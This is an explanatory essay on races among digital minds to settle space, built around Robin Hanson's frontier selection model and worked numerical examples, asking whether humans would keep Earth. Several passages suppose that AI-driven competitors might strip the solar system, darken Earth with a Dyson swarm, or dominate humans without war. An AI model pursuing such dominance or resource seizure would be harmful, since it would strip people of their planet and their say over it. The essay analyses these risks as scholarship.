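# Races to settle space and whether humans would keep Earth

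## The question and the background it needs

Writers on the long-term future often suppose that digital minds, rather than people, will settle space. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether an artificial intelligence or an emulated human brain. If such minds become numerous, groups of them may compete for the matter and energy beyond Earth, and so may the states and firms that rely on them. Opinions differ sharply on how that competition would affect people still living on Earth.

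The departure view holds that a race to settle space would draw competitors away from Earth. Nearly everything worth having lies elsewhere, and anyone who delays would lose it to faster rivals, so Earth would come to matter little to them. Its inhabitants would be safe without a treaty or an army because nobody would want what they have.

In the depletion view, the same race has a much worse outcome. A competitor that wants to reach the stars before its rivals needs energy and material now, and the nearest supply is the home system, meaning the Sun and everything that orbits it. So competitors strip the home system before they leave, if they leave at all, and override any law that protects Earth because it slows them down. People on Earth could lose their sunlight, or keep it but lose any say over their planet.

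The disagreement appeared in an early form on a mailing list in March 1998. The economist Robin Hanson had announced a paper on interstellar races, and the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between settled regions, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that this would last very long, and added that one would need a model to tell. A key question in Anders Sandberg's *Space races* is whether it is rational to spend much of the available resources on expansion, or whether even very aggressive settlers would leave significant amounts behind. Earth is also an unusual interior because the race begins there, so every competitor is close by before the first launch.

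Nobody has observed a race to settle space, so the arguments on both sides about whether humans would keep Earth are theoretical. They depend on assumptions about technology and motives that could be wrong.

### What digital minds change

Humans are poorly suited to settling space because they need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and their children take about two decades to grow up. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes how digital minds might avoid these limits. A computer can copy software exactly and quickly, so a new mind requires only the hardware to run it, and hardware can multiply as long as its output pays for more. A digital population could therefore grow exponentially until it reached some other limit. This could take a fraction of a human lifetime, while the same growth would take human populations centuries. Each copy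 starts as a competent adult and need not be affected by pollution, disease or a hostile environment.

Shulman and Bostrom add that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people, perhaps millions, given enough hardware. They infer this partly from the clock speeds of chips, which far exceed the firing rates of neurons. That comparison is loose, because a clock cycle is not equivalent to a thought, but the case for rapid settlement does not depend on faster thinking. It is enough that digital minds could be copied and are hardy. They would still need things like power, cooling and spare parts, but they could get these far from any biosphere.

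Given all this, a very small craft could conceivably settle another star system. Such a craft, called a seed, would turn the raw resources there into a colony, which would then launch more seeds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, says the first successful missions to other stars would not need to carry living humans, only information and the machinery for growth. It also estimates that in an economy where robots build more robots, output could double every few years, or even every few months.

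### The home system in numbers

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth catches very little of it. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres at a distance of 150 million kilometres. Divide the area of that disc by the area of a whole sphere at the same distance and the result is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. This agrees with the rounded 2 × 10¹⁷ watts that the philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives for Earth's share. (The figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is two-billionths, about four times too high and presumably a slip for one two-billionth.)

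Ord estimates that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts of power. Suppose an industrial economy started there and doubled its power use every year. After fourteen years it would need as much power as all the sunlight that falls on Earth, and after another thirty-one it would need the entire output of the Sun. The growth rate is invented, so these dates are not predictions. But at any steady rate of doubling, the economy would outgrow Earth's sunlight after about fourteen doublings, and the next thirty-one would depend on energy from space.

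The natural way to collect that energy is a Dyson swarm, many collectors that orbit the Sun and together capture much or all of its light. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would leave the planet dark unless its builders let through the tiny fraction of light that Earth needs.

The idea that nobody would bother with a planet as small as Earth is stronger for energy than for building material. The planets together have about 447 times Earth's mass, so Earth holds about 0.2 per cent of planetary mass, while Jupiter holds over 70 per cent. Earth is negligible to a competitor who wants hydrogen, but it matters more to one who wants rock and metal, because it has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets.

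### Distance and the limit on speed

Nothing travels faster than light. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach Earth and a little over four hours to reach Neptune, but light from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun, takes 4.2 years to reach us. A government on Earth could in principle police the other planets, because it could send an order and receive a reply within hours. But to police even the nearest star, it would have to act on news more than four years old and wait more than four more years for its orders to arrive.

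The speed of light also limits growth. The volume of space that settlers can have reached grows at most with the cube of the time since they set out, and a population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow that volume. Digital minds that multiply without restraint will therefore run short of resources, however fast their ships are.

The expansion of the universe also limits travel over the longest distances. Gravity holds together the Milky Way and its 54 companions in the Local Group, but the space between such groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. Let a(t) be the scale of the universe at time t, with today's value set at 1. A light signal that leaves now will cover, measured in today's distances, the integral of c/a(t) from now to the infinite future, where c is the speed of light. If a(t) grows exponentially, each later stretch of the journey adds less than the one before,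 and the total is finite. The standard forecast is that distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years. Pure exponential growth at that rate would give a limit of 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light-years. Ord's fuller calculation, which accounts for the expansion not yet being purely exponential, gives 16.5 billion.

The reachable universe is everything inside that sphere, including about 20 billion galaxies. Cosmologists call its edge the event horizon. The standard-model figures in *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2025) imply that galaxies at a redshift of about 1.8, whose light has been stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength, are crossing that edge now. Astronomers will continue to see light these galaxies emitted in the past, but nothing that leaves here today can ever reach them. The distance a craft can reach is proportional to its speed, and the volume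 within reach is proportional to the cube of its speed, so settlers who averaged a tenth of light speed would reach only a thousandth as much matter.

The reachable universe is also shrinking, though Ord argues that the loss is too slow to be much reason to hurry. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, or one part in five billion. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the whole venture even one part in five billion better or safer. A single civilisation with no rivals could thus leave Earth and its sunlight alone for a million years and lose almost nothing. The pressure that both views rely on therefore has to come from competitors.

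These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, which cosmologists have begun to doubt. *ΛCDM* (2025), a paper on the standard cosmological model and its alternatives, describes evidence of three to four standard deviations that dark energy varies, based on the DESI galaxy survey combined with other data. In the simple model that fits those data, the acceleration does not last. Lea (2026) reported opposing research in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, while Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, described hints of a remote possibility that the cosmos will one day collapse. If the acceleration ends, the limits above need a new analysis, as Ord acknowledges. The outcome would make little difference to Earth. It might remove one weak reason to hurry to settle space, but competition from rivals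 would remain.

### Why unowned resources invite a race

Here, a commons is a resource that nobody owns and anybody may use, such as a fishing ground on the open sea. A crew that holds back so the stock can recover bears the whole loss, while other crews catch the fish it spared. Each crew therefore fishes harder than it would if they could all agree to binding limits, and together they may ruin a fishery that every one of them would rather keep.

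The cosmic commons is the matter and energy of space that nobody yet owns. Unlike a fishery, a star system may go whole to whoever arrives first. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes this in his model of a settlement race because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty system when light speed limits all travel. Under this rule, competitors gain by pre-emption, which means taking a resource before a rival can. A head start is then worthwhile even if getting it wastes much of what a competitor already has. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* suggests that settlers may send ever faster and riskier probes on ever longer journeys for a chance at being first. His phrase "burning the cosmic commons" refers to using up resources to outrun rivals, which leaves less for whatever the settlers wanted them for.

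All of this depends on competitors being unable to make binding agreements, not on their being unusually greedy. Hanson (2008) himself says that whether our descendants plunder their surroundings or use them sparingly depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Coordination is much more plausible between planets, a few light-hours apart, than between stars, so Hanson's reason for treating distant systems as free for the taking does not apply to the asteroids or to sunlight.

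There is currently no settled division of the solar system's resources. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, observe that the overwhelming majority of future resources, even within the solar system, lie off Earth, and conclude that existing territorial and property arrangements offer no stable framework. Until there is one, a competitor who spares sunlight or rock for Earth's sake leaves them for rivals to take.

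### Three questions that come apart

Whether the competitors will leave, whether Earth will stay physically habitable, and whether humans will keep control of it are separate questions, but people who argue about races into space tend to assume that answering one settles the others. One might call an Earth that stays habitable and under the control of biological humans a homeland, and humans could lose it in several ways.

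Even if every competitor eventually leaves the solar system, they may first build a swarm around the Sun, and a century of darkness would be enough to kill everyone on Earth. Even if nobody blocks the sunlight, industry on Earth could make the planet unliveable through waste heat alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an extreme example in which, without anyone intending harm or needing to go to space, fusion plants produce half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth and warm the planet by tens of degrees.

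People on Earth could also lose control of the planet while its air and sunlight stayed the same. Bostrom and Shulman describe a society with access to space resources that outgrows societies without it, until the others are powerless in any conflict. They think a race to reach that point may be likelier than an immediate and costly attack. But once one side has overwhelming dominance, coercion may take few resources and so be more attractive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the leading country or company might come to dominate the rest without any military action, and without making them poorer in absolute terms. People on Earth could then be richer than ever and still hold their planet only because someone else allowed it.

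Each question needs different evidence. Models of how a frontier selects its settlers, and reasons a digital mind might stay near its neighbours, help predict whether competitors would leave, but they are little help in predicting how much sunlight would reach Earth in the meantime. Energy budgets and climate physics help determine whether Earth could stay habitable. Even if these show that competitors could spare Earth by giving up very little, a competitor in a hurry might not give up even that. Whether humans keep control of Earth depends on growth rates, military balance and law, and humans may have none of these in their favour even if the climate stays good.

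## How a race at the frontier selects for speed

Nobody knows what digital minds would want from space, so it is hard to forecast their behavior from their motives. Hanson's 1998 paper starts instead from the frontier, the outer edge of a spreading wave of settlement. Once the wave has travelled far enough, only the groups with the fastest strategies remain at its edge, whether their founders wanted speed or had some other aim that happened to make them fast. Hanson calls this a selection effect and credits the idea to a comment by Carl Feynman.

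Suppose half of all settlers prefer to spend a thousand years at each star before moving on, while the other half leave after a century. After a few dozen moves, everyone at the frontier will descend from the half that left sooner, even if no one changes their mind and the slower settlers survive. In *Burning Cosmic Commons*, a post to a mailing list, Hanson (1999) wrote that anyone who stays behind to use local resources gets "selected out of the frontier of the wave".

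The paper has never appeared in a journal. By March 1999 *Icarus*, a journal of planetary science, had asked Hanson to revise and resubmit it, and nine years later he was still citing it as a working paper. Still, a reader can check its main results by hand, and they follow from its assumptions, though it is harder to decide where those assumptions hold.

### What the model assumes

In the model, space is nearly empty except for oases, which are resource-rich places such as star systems. Each colony sends seeds to oases farther out.

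Whoever lands first at an empty oasis keeps it. The light-speed limit is one reason to doubt that anyone could enforce a prior claim. Hanson also doubted it in his 1998 exchange with Dai, arguing that colonists without property rights already move as fast as they can, so any rules that have an effect will slow people down, and anyone who breaks them will pull ahead. The effort needed to catch the rule-breakers then grows roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai suggested that other colonists could stigmatise the rule-breakers' descendants and attack them whenever they met. Hanson answered that those who stayed ahead of the wave might not care.

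Latecomers also cannot easily take an oasis by force. In his 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than a successful invasion would require. Competitors therefore race to arrive first, and conquest plays little part.

Hanson assumes that the oases are all alike, that space is equally dangerous everywhere, and that a colony's resources depend only on how long it has been growing. Seeds fly much farther than the gap between neighbouring oases, so the exact position of each oasis makes no difference. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, even though the colonists' minds could be much faster than people's, because he has in mind a time when they know the laws of physics well and have already explored a very wide range of designs.

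The remaining assumptions are that the colonists have varied aims, or aims that change often enough to produce variety, that each colony is free to act on its own aims, that its descendants mostly share them, and that the process runs for many generations. The variety is needed only while selection is at work. Hanson's calculation of how colonists behave applies later, when selection has left a population whose members all do much the same thing, so he treats them all as having the same preferences.

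Digital minds might vary little, since a mind that copies itself exactly passes on its aims unchanged. A correspondent suggested in 1998 that mutation among the colonising machines would produce squatters who stayed put. Hanson found this plausible but said it was unclear how much mutation there would be. With very little, selection could act only on the strategies that competitors brought from the home system. Those might be enough, since Hanson argues in the 2008 chapter that even one or two colonists determined to win the race, whatever it took, could make the model accurate, given enough generations of competition.

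### The growth formula

The central quantity in the model is the number of living seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next stop. Hanson calls it G:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C(v,h) A(bx))

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the length of each hop, and v is the speed of the seeds.
- T is the time from one landing to the next. The flight takes x/v, so T − x/v is the time the colony spends at its oasis before it launches. This wait has its own symbol, s.
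- R(s) is the amount of resources that a colony has for making seeds after a wait of s, once it has paid for its launch facility.
- h is the hardness of a seed, meaning its ability to survive the journey.
- C(v,h) is the cost of launching one more seed, which may be higher for faster or harder seeds.
- A(bx) is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the hop on average.
- b controls how quickly seeds are lost with distance. It depends on v and h, and a harder seed has a lower b.

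Dividing R by C gives the number of seeds launched, and dividing that by A gives G, the number that survive. If a colony can launch a million seeds and one in a thousand survives, G is 1,000.

In the simplest case, mortality is constant, so a seed faces the same risk in every light-year it crosses. *Space races* gives a physical reason to expect something like this. A craft with cross-section σ sweeps out a volume σL over a distance L. If dangerous dust grains have density ρ, the craft's chance of missing them all is e^(−σLρ), so settlers must send about e^(σLρ) craft for one to arrive. In Hanson's notation, b would be σρ. The number of seeds needed then grows exponentially with distance. If a colony must launch ten seeds to get one across a certain distance, it must launch a hundred for twice that distance and a thousand for three times.

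At the very edge of settlement, every oasis ahead is empty, so a surviving seed always has somewhere to land. The fastest advance that colonists can sustain there is the solution to this problem:

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

The colonists choose x, T, v and h. Each generation covers a distance x in a time T, so x/T is their average speed, including the waits. G must be at least 1, which means that each colony must, on average, replace itself. Hanson uses w for the highest average speed that meets this condition.

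At the frontier, faster colonists displace any who advance at less than w. Suppose each colony in a slower group delivers six living seeds to the next stop, when it needs only one to keep the line going. A colony could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, lose more of its seeds, and still deliver two or three. Its descendants would then grow in number while pulling ahead of everyone else, and they would become the new edge. They can be displaced in the same way, and the process stops only when each colony delivers just one living seed (G = 1) and the speed has reached w.

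The paper's first result is that, at a stable leading edge, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives, on average, to found a new colony, whether the colony launches ten seeds or ten trillion. Hanson points out that plants reproduce in much the same way, since a plant may scatter thousands of seeds and leave one successor on average.

### A worked example

Hanson mostly leaves R, C and A as general functions, so the numbers in this example are invented. Resources are measured by the number of seeds they could produce, so C is 1. A colony's resources after s years are given by ln R(s) = 27.6 − 1380/s, where ln is the natural logarithm. Seeds fly at half the speed of light (0.5c). Mortality is constant at one expected loss per light-year, so A = e^x with x in light-years, and a seed has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving each light-year.

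With this growth curve, a colony doesn't have enough resources to launch a single seed for its first fifty years. After that its resources multiply very quickly, though the percentage growth rate is always falling. If a colony never launched anything, its resources would approach e^27.6, enough for about a trillion seeds.

At the frontier G is 1, so R must equal A, and therefore x = ln R. The longest hop a colony can sustain after waiting s years is

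x = 27.6 − 1380/s

Seeds take two years to fly each light-year, however long the colony has waited. The wave therefore advances fastest when the colony maximises the distance gained per year of waiting, x/s = 27.6/s − 1380/s². The derivative is zero when s = 2760/27.6, or 100 years. By then the colony can launch e^13.8 seeds, or about 985,000. They fly 13.8 light-years in 27.6 years, so with the 100-year wait a generation takes 127.6 years, and the wave advances at 13.8/127.6 of the speed of light, about 0.108c.

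| Wait | Seeds launched | Hop | Time per generation | Speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 31,000 | 10.35 light-years | 100.7 years | 0.103c |
| 100 years | 985,000 | 13.8 light-years | 127.6 years | 0.108c |
| 150 years | 98 million | 18.4 light-years | 186.8 years | 0.099c |

The best time for a colony to leave is after 100 years, when one more year of growth would add 0.138 light-years to its hop, the same as its average gain per year so far. Leaving after 80 years is too soon, because another year would add 0.22 light-years, compared with an average of 0.13. By 150 years the colony has waited too long, since another year would add only 0.06 light-years, compared with an average of 0.12.

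These differences in speed are only 5 to 9 per cent, but the first colonists to reach a star system get all of it. Colonists who wait 100 years reach a system 41.4 light-years from the start in three hops, after 383 years. Those who wait 80 years need four hops and arrive after 403 years, when the 100-year colonists have already owned the system for twenty years. The 80-year colonists were ahead at the beginning, landing at their first stop twenty years before their rivals flew past it. Colonists who wait 150 years take 560 years to reach a system 55.2 light-years away, arriving fifty years after the 100-year colonists. After 10,000 years, the colonists who wait 80 years are about 54 light-years behind the frontier, and those who wait 150 years are about 96 light-years behind.

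A colony would be unlikely to win by waiting 100 years and then aiming farther. With a hop of 15 light-years, it would advance at 0.115c, faster than anything in the table, but G would be only 0.3. Each generation would have fewer than a third as many colonies as the last, and after ten generations about six lines in a million would survive. A cautious colony that hopped only 12 light-years would leave six successors, but they would advance at 0.097c and lose the frontier.

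Faster seeds would not speed up the wave much in this example. Even if they flew at the speed of light, the wave would move at only 0.121c, because colonists spend most of each generation building at the oases.

A colony that leaves after 100 years has about a million seeds' worth of resources, a millionth of what it could eventually have built up. It leaves the rest behind because it would lose the frontier if it waited. This suggests that colonists in a race would leave long before they had exhausted a star system, which would support the departure view, but the fraction they build up first depends heavily on how growth slows down. With a curve of this shape, a colony always leaves with the square root of its eventual total, counted in seeds, however dangerous the journey is. If it instead grew at a steady rate after a start-up period, until it suddenly ran out of resources, each extra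 year would be worth more than the average year right up to the end, so it would stay until it had used everything. We can't tell from the selection argument which curve is more realistic.

### Why colonists would pay so much for hardness

Constant mortality leads to another of Hanson's results, that a trillion plain seeds are equivalent to a million seeds twice as penetrating, or a thousand seeds four times as penetrating. Suppose a route is so dangerous that only one plain seed in a trillion gets through. A seed with half the loss rate has the same odds over the whole route as a plain seed has over half of it. Those odds are one in a million, because the chances of surviving each half multiply to give one in a trillion. A colony therefore needs to send a million of these seeds to expect one survivor, or only a thousand if it halves the loss rate again.

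Halving b turns A into its square root, so a colony at the frontier would be willing to spend up to √A times as many resources on each seed. In the worked example, with nearly a million plain seeds, it would spend almost a thousand times as many resources on a seed that was twice as hard. If the extra hardness required no extra resources, the best wait would still be 100 years, but each hop would double to 27.6 light-years and the wave would speed up from 0.108c to 0.178c.

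In his 2008 chapter, Hanson expects that under such incentives frontier colonists would spend little on luxuries when the same resources could speed up growth or travel. They would neglect what happens to an oasis after their seeds have gone, and they would accept high risks for each seed because independent losses average out over a wide frontier. He adds that they could still find value and happiness in their lives. How much they would gain over rivals with more generous habits is disputed, but in the model even a small gain in speed is enough, given time.

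### Why later generations stay longer

Not every colony stays at the edge. Small variations in timing and distance leave some colonists behind, in regions where others already hold many of the oases. To work out what they would do, Hanson adds two quantities. Q is the probability that a seed lands at an unoccupied oasis, and U is the value to colonists of having a seed land successfully at a given place and time. (The paper's glossary defines Q as the chance of landing at an occupied oasis, but that is a slip, because the equations work only with the definition in the main text.) A colony chooses its hop, its timing and its type of seed to get the highest value of

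U(here, now) = G × Q(there, then) × U(there, then)

If a colony waits another year to launch its seeds, its resources will grow by some percentage. But the seeds will land a year later, when other colonists may have taken more of the oases they could have used. The daughter colonies can still launch their own seeds on schedule, but they will have had one less year to grow. The parent should launch once its growth rate no longer exceeds the combined losses from added congestion and the daughters' delay.

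A daughter waits longer than its parent did before launching. The parent launched when its growth rate had fallen to a level that just offset both the congestion and the year the daughter lost by the delay. The loss from that year equals the growth rate at which the daughter itself will launch, so the daughter launches at a lower growth rate than its parent did. Because growth slows with time, it takes longer to reach that lower rate. This is Hanson's result that succeeding generations stay longer at their oases before they send out seeds.

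On the invented growth curve, growth falls to 13.8 per cent a year after 100 years and to 10 per cent after about 117. If added congestion accounts for 3.8 percentage points of the parent's threshold, the parent leaves after 100 years and its daughter stays for about 117. At the frontier itself, where all the targets are empty and Q stays at 1, the threshold never drops and every generation leaves after the same wait. The result therefore applies only to lines of colonists that are falling back from the frontier.

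### How much selection there would be

Some models of galactic settlement have no selection effect. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), probes have a fixed maximum speed and range, and every newly settled system has the same properties as the first. These assumptions are reasonable for studying how a settlement front moves among drifting stars, but they prevent any colony from outrunning another by having a better strategy, so the model cannot test Hanson's argument.

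*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) tested this more closely by simulating civilisations in an artificial Milky Way and giving each one a colonisation strategy at random. Some strategies were mutualist, meaning that settlers lived within the means of their surroundings, and others were parasitic. The mutualists did better when interstellar travel was inefficient, much as slow-breeding species do on remote islands, but parasitic strategies eventually won when colonisation was fast enough. This result agrees with Hanson's view of the direction of selection, but it also suggests that selection favours restraint below some threshold speed. The paper concludes that mutualism is probably dominant in the Galaxy, because travelling fast enough for parasitic strategies to win would take an extremely large amount of energy per ton.

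A more serious difficulty is that selection needs many generations to work. Hanson's colonists get them because they travel in short hops. *Space races* contrasts this with a plan in which settlers send probes directly to other galaxies and pass through only a few generations. In the worked example, the fastest colonists would need over 7,000 hops to cross the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way if there were one expected loss per light-year. With one loss per thousand light-years and the same growth curve, each hop would be 13,800 light-years long, and they would need about seven.

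The penalty for a poor strategy would also nearly vanish. Flights would take tens of thousands of years, so it would hardly matter whether a colony waited 80 years or 100. The hasty colonists would be slower by about 0.02 per cent instead of 5 per cent. They would still lose a perfectly predictable race, but small chance delays could easily outweigh the difference. If space turns out to be fairly safe to cross, the first colonists' motives could persist at the frontier for a very long time.

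Hanson and his co-authors used the selection argument again in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), a paper about civilisations that expand and visibly change the regions they occupy. They observe that species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to expand into new territory when they could, and that repeated expansion often selects for behaviour that enables more of it. Individuals' motives mostly don't affect this process. They expect competition and the large-scale uniformity of the universe to produce a steady speed of expansion. But they call these tendencies "hardly iron laws of nature", and they allow that any one civilisation may have only a tiny chance of expanding this way. That chance may be enough to explain what astronomers see, since a few exceptions could fill most of the universe, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting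 what would happen to a particular planet such as Earth.

Hanson was also modest about the model in 2008, estimating "at least a 5 percent chance" that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now. He based this on personal judgement, without a calculation. Because both figures are minimums, the estimate allows for the model fitting most of our descendants, but also for a 95 per cent chance that it fits fewer than one in twenty. Hanson thought that even meeting these minimums would be very good for a forecast so far ahead, and he offered the model partly as a clear baseline for comparing other scenarios.

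### The first launches from Earth

The frontier in the 2008 chapter is hundreds of thousands of years old. But whether humans would keep Earth may be decided around the time of the first launches, when several of the model's assumptions would be false.

No selection would have taken place before the first groups left, so they would have whatever aims their makers and their own history had given them. Some might be slow, cautious or fond of Earth. A selection effect can explain why such groups would later be missing from the frontier, but it gives no reason to think they would be missing from the home system at the start.

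Technology would not be fixed either. According to *Space races*, a craft that leaves after a delay d at speed v₂ will reach a target at distance L before one that leaves now at a lower speed v₁ if L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) is greater than d. A craft would take 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed and 21 at a fifth, so anyone who expected to make that improvement within 21 years would do better to wait. The case for waiting is stronger over longer distances. *Space races* calculates that on a journey of a billion light-years, at close to the speed of light, even one more billionth of light speed is worth a year's delay. It adds that a weaker group might prefer to launch early and in secret, since it would probably lose a race in which everyone waited for the best technology.

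An early launch would also be easier to punish. Hanson argues that as long as the economy near Earth is growing or innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions could overrun anyone who left against the wishes of those at home. This power fades as growth at home slows and the colonists get farther away. Property rights would therefore be easiest to enforce early and close to home.

In the model, each oasis is empty until one colony lands there and has it to itself. But the home system is already inhabited, and every competitor starts there. The function R(s) gives the resources of a colony that grows unopposed. It doesn't cover competitors that grow by taking sunlight or rock from their neighbours, or that attack their neighbours before they can launch. The model may therefore be least informative about the kind of conflict people on Earth would have most reason to fear.

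The treatment of risk would also need to change. A frontier colony can accept losing almost all its seeds because its line continues through colonies elsewhere. Before the first successful landing there are no other colonies, and one disaster in the home system could end the line. Hanson himself says that risk aversion and changing technology are especially important to consider at the beginning of colonisation.

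The shape of the front makes a smaller difference. Far from its origin, a wave of settlement has an almost flat front, so one surviving seed per colony is enough to keep it going. Close to the origin, the front is a small sphere that grows quickly. Its surface area increases fourfold between 13.8 and 27.6 light-years from the Sun, so each colony would need four surviving seeds to settle the new shell as densely as the old one. With the invented growth curve, the best wait would then lengthen to about 105 years and the wave would slow to just under 0.1c. This is consistent with the 2008 chapter, where colonists behind a round front stay longer at each oasis and travel more slowly.

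Hanson notes that the model might still inform the strategies of the earliest competitors if they happened to begin with the preferences that selection would eventually favour, or if they wanted their descendants to be among those selected. In the second case, a competitor could adopt a frontier strategy from the start, rather than after thousands of generations of selection. It would not necessarily rush to leave, however, because colonists in Hanson's model who face constant mortality launch only once growth at home has begun to slow.

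## Who would remain near Earth

Even if a race draws competitors towards the stars, some might stay behind and others might arrive later. In 1998, an exchange between Hanson and Dai on property rights led them to disagree about the interiors of settled regions. Dai suggested that colonists with a common ancestry might respect one another's claims, so that violations occurred only at the borders between their regions. Hanson replied that each region would still fear falling behind its neighbours and want maximum speed. Dai answered that he expected each region to concentrate its resources on its border, leaving a quiet interior, and he thought this might explain why nobody has observed a wave of settlement.

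Hanson doubted that the quiet would last and explained it differently. His paper suggested that a wave of colonists might already have passed our solar system without staying long enough to build anything visible. Both men described a quiet region behind the frontier, but people on Earth would be much safer in Dai's version, where settlers hardly use the interior, than in Hanson's, where they use whatever helps them grow quickly and abandon the rest.

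In his 2008 chapter, Hanson described something closer to Dai's regions. A very intense race might favour "threads" of colonists who cooperate along a whole path of settlement, keeping outsiders away and making sure their seeds do not head for the same oasis. These colonists would have fewer rivals to fear in the interior, but they would cooperate to use it more efficiently, which would not help preserve it.

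### What colonists in a race would leave unused

The 1998 paper gives the departure view its best theoretical support. Hanson shows that colonists behind the frontier will not tolerate growth below a certain rate. A colony that waits another year lets the frontier move farther away, so its seeds must fly farther to make up the distance, and more of them die on the way. Waiting is worthwhile only if the colony grows by enough to replace those extra losses. The lowest growth rate it will accept is

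m × vw / (v − w)

where m is the lowest rate at which seeds die per light-year, v is the highest speed they can reach, and w is the speed of the frontier.

Suppose the frontier moves at a tenth of light speed, seeds fly at up to half of light speed, and even the safest stretch of space destroys seeds at a rate of 20 per cent per light-year. Each year of waiting then adds 0.125 light-years to the flight, which destroys about another 2.5 per cent of the seeds. A colony growing more slowly than 2.5 per cent a year would do better to leave. These numbers are invented, but Hanson's assumptions always imply some minimum growth rate, and colonists would ignore any resource that could not support growth above it.

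He also derives an upper limit on the share of oases that colonists occupy. As a region fills up, fewer seeds find an empty oasis. Each colony in the model founds at least one successor on average, so a seed's chance of finding an empty oasis must be at least one divided by the largest number of seeds a colony could build. Some oases must therefore stay empty, because that chance would be zero if all of them were full.

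This limit is extremely loose. In the example above, a colony could build at most about a trillion seeds. If seeds chose their targets at random, the limit would allow colonists to occupy all but one oasis in a trillion, and the Milky Way probably has fewer than a trillion stars. The slow-yielding resources that colonists would leave at an oasis therefore support the departure view more than the oases they would never reach do.

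Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks. He suggests that collecting most of a star's light might take too long to give colonists an acceptable return. If so, the Sun might keep shining on Earth during the race. He was trying to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight, and he cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars in which surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. But the survey is weak evidence for his explanation, because astronomers would see the same unused starlight if no colonists had ever been there.

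Few colonists would stay to use what remained. When he announced the paper, Hanson wrote that anyone left behind after a launch would try to leave as soon as possible. The paper derives this for cases where the launch slows growth at the oasis. In other cases, a colony might deliberately hold back a little capital to launch later. The share it keeps depends on how quickly the penalty for delay shrinks, compared with how quickly growth slows as the colony uses up resources. If the penalty shrinks by 0.1 per cent a year, and the growth rate falls by 5 percentage points each time resource use multiplies by 2.7, the colony keeps about 2 per cent of its capital. Some colonists might also stay by accident, or because their minds were built into fixed equipment such as the launchers.

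Others have given simpler reasons to expect digital minds to leave Earth. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, told a United Nations summit that most resources are in space and that AIs would spread across the galaxy, where humans could not follow. One of his reasons was that little of the Sun's light reaches Earth. This is a good reason to leave the biosphere, but a competitor could collect the rest of the light without leaving the solar system.

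In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) expected Earth's voters to drive robot-run companies into space by imposing high taxes on large and dangerous plants. Energy is cheap in space, and the vacuum suits machines better than living things. A seed on an asteroid could grow into a research station of almost any size. Any human who wanted to exceed legal limits on enhancement would have to give up the rights of a human being and leave Earth, with enough money to set up a home in space.

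In Moravec's account, humans keep Earth because the law reserves it for them. He assumes that robots cannot vote, that laws built into their minds bind them, and that human voters stay in charge, so he assumes much of what the departure view needs to prove. He also expects space near Earth to stay occupied. The companies' space divisions would keep designing products for customers on Earth. Some minds with no remaining ties to Earth would defend territory near the planets or close to the Sun, while others would leave for the stars. Minds that failed to keep up might lose their material and energy to their neighbours. Moravec thought the companies on Earth might need to organise a planetary defence.

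### How a few stayers could refill a region

Hanson reached a similar conclusion about settled regions in his 2008 chapter. If colonists cared only about the race, he argues, most oases far behind the frontier would contain wrecked seeds and deserted colonies, with the best resources gone. But colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally use a tiny fraction of their resources for something else. When a launch leaves a colony with a little capital, those who remain can give up on the frontier and develop their own oasis.

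Leaving some resources to colonists who stay would slow a line of colonies very little. In the worked example of a colony that launches after 100 years, suppose every colony on one line of descent leaves 1 per cent of its launch resources behind. Each hop becomes about 0.01 light-years shorter, and the line advances about 0.06 per cent more slowly. After 10,000 years, it is only 0.6 light-years behind the frontier, compared with 54 light-years for colonists who always launch twenty years too soon. The colonists who stay have almost a whole star system to grow into, since those who left took only about a millionth of what the colony could eventually have built up.

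The stayers could be rare and still fill the region. Suppose they remain at one oasis in a thousand, and the number of developed oases doubles every thousand years as they send out seeds of their own. They would occupy all the oases after about 10,000 years. If they remained at only one oasis in a million, this would take about 20,000 years, only twice as long. These numbers are again invented.

Hanson expects the first stayers at an oasis to keep it, because they can easily repel later arrivals. The mix of colonists in a region would depend on which groups were at the frontier when it passed and how often each group left stayers behind. Those who began staying earlier could claim more of the deserted oases nearby. The race selects only weakly against leaving anyone behind, so Hanson thinks the stayers' habits could be somewhat arbitrary. Local selection might eventually favour some habits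 over others, but he does not try to work out which.

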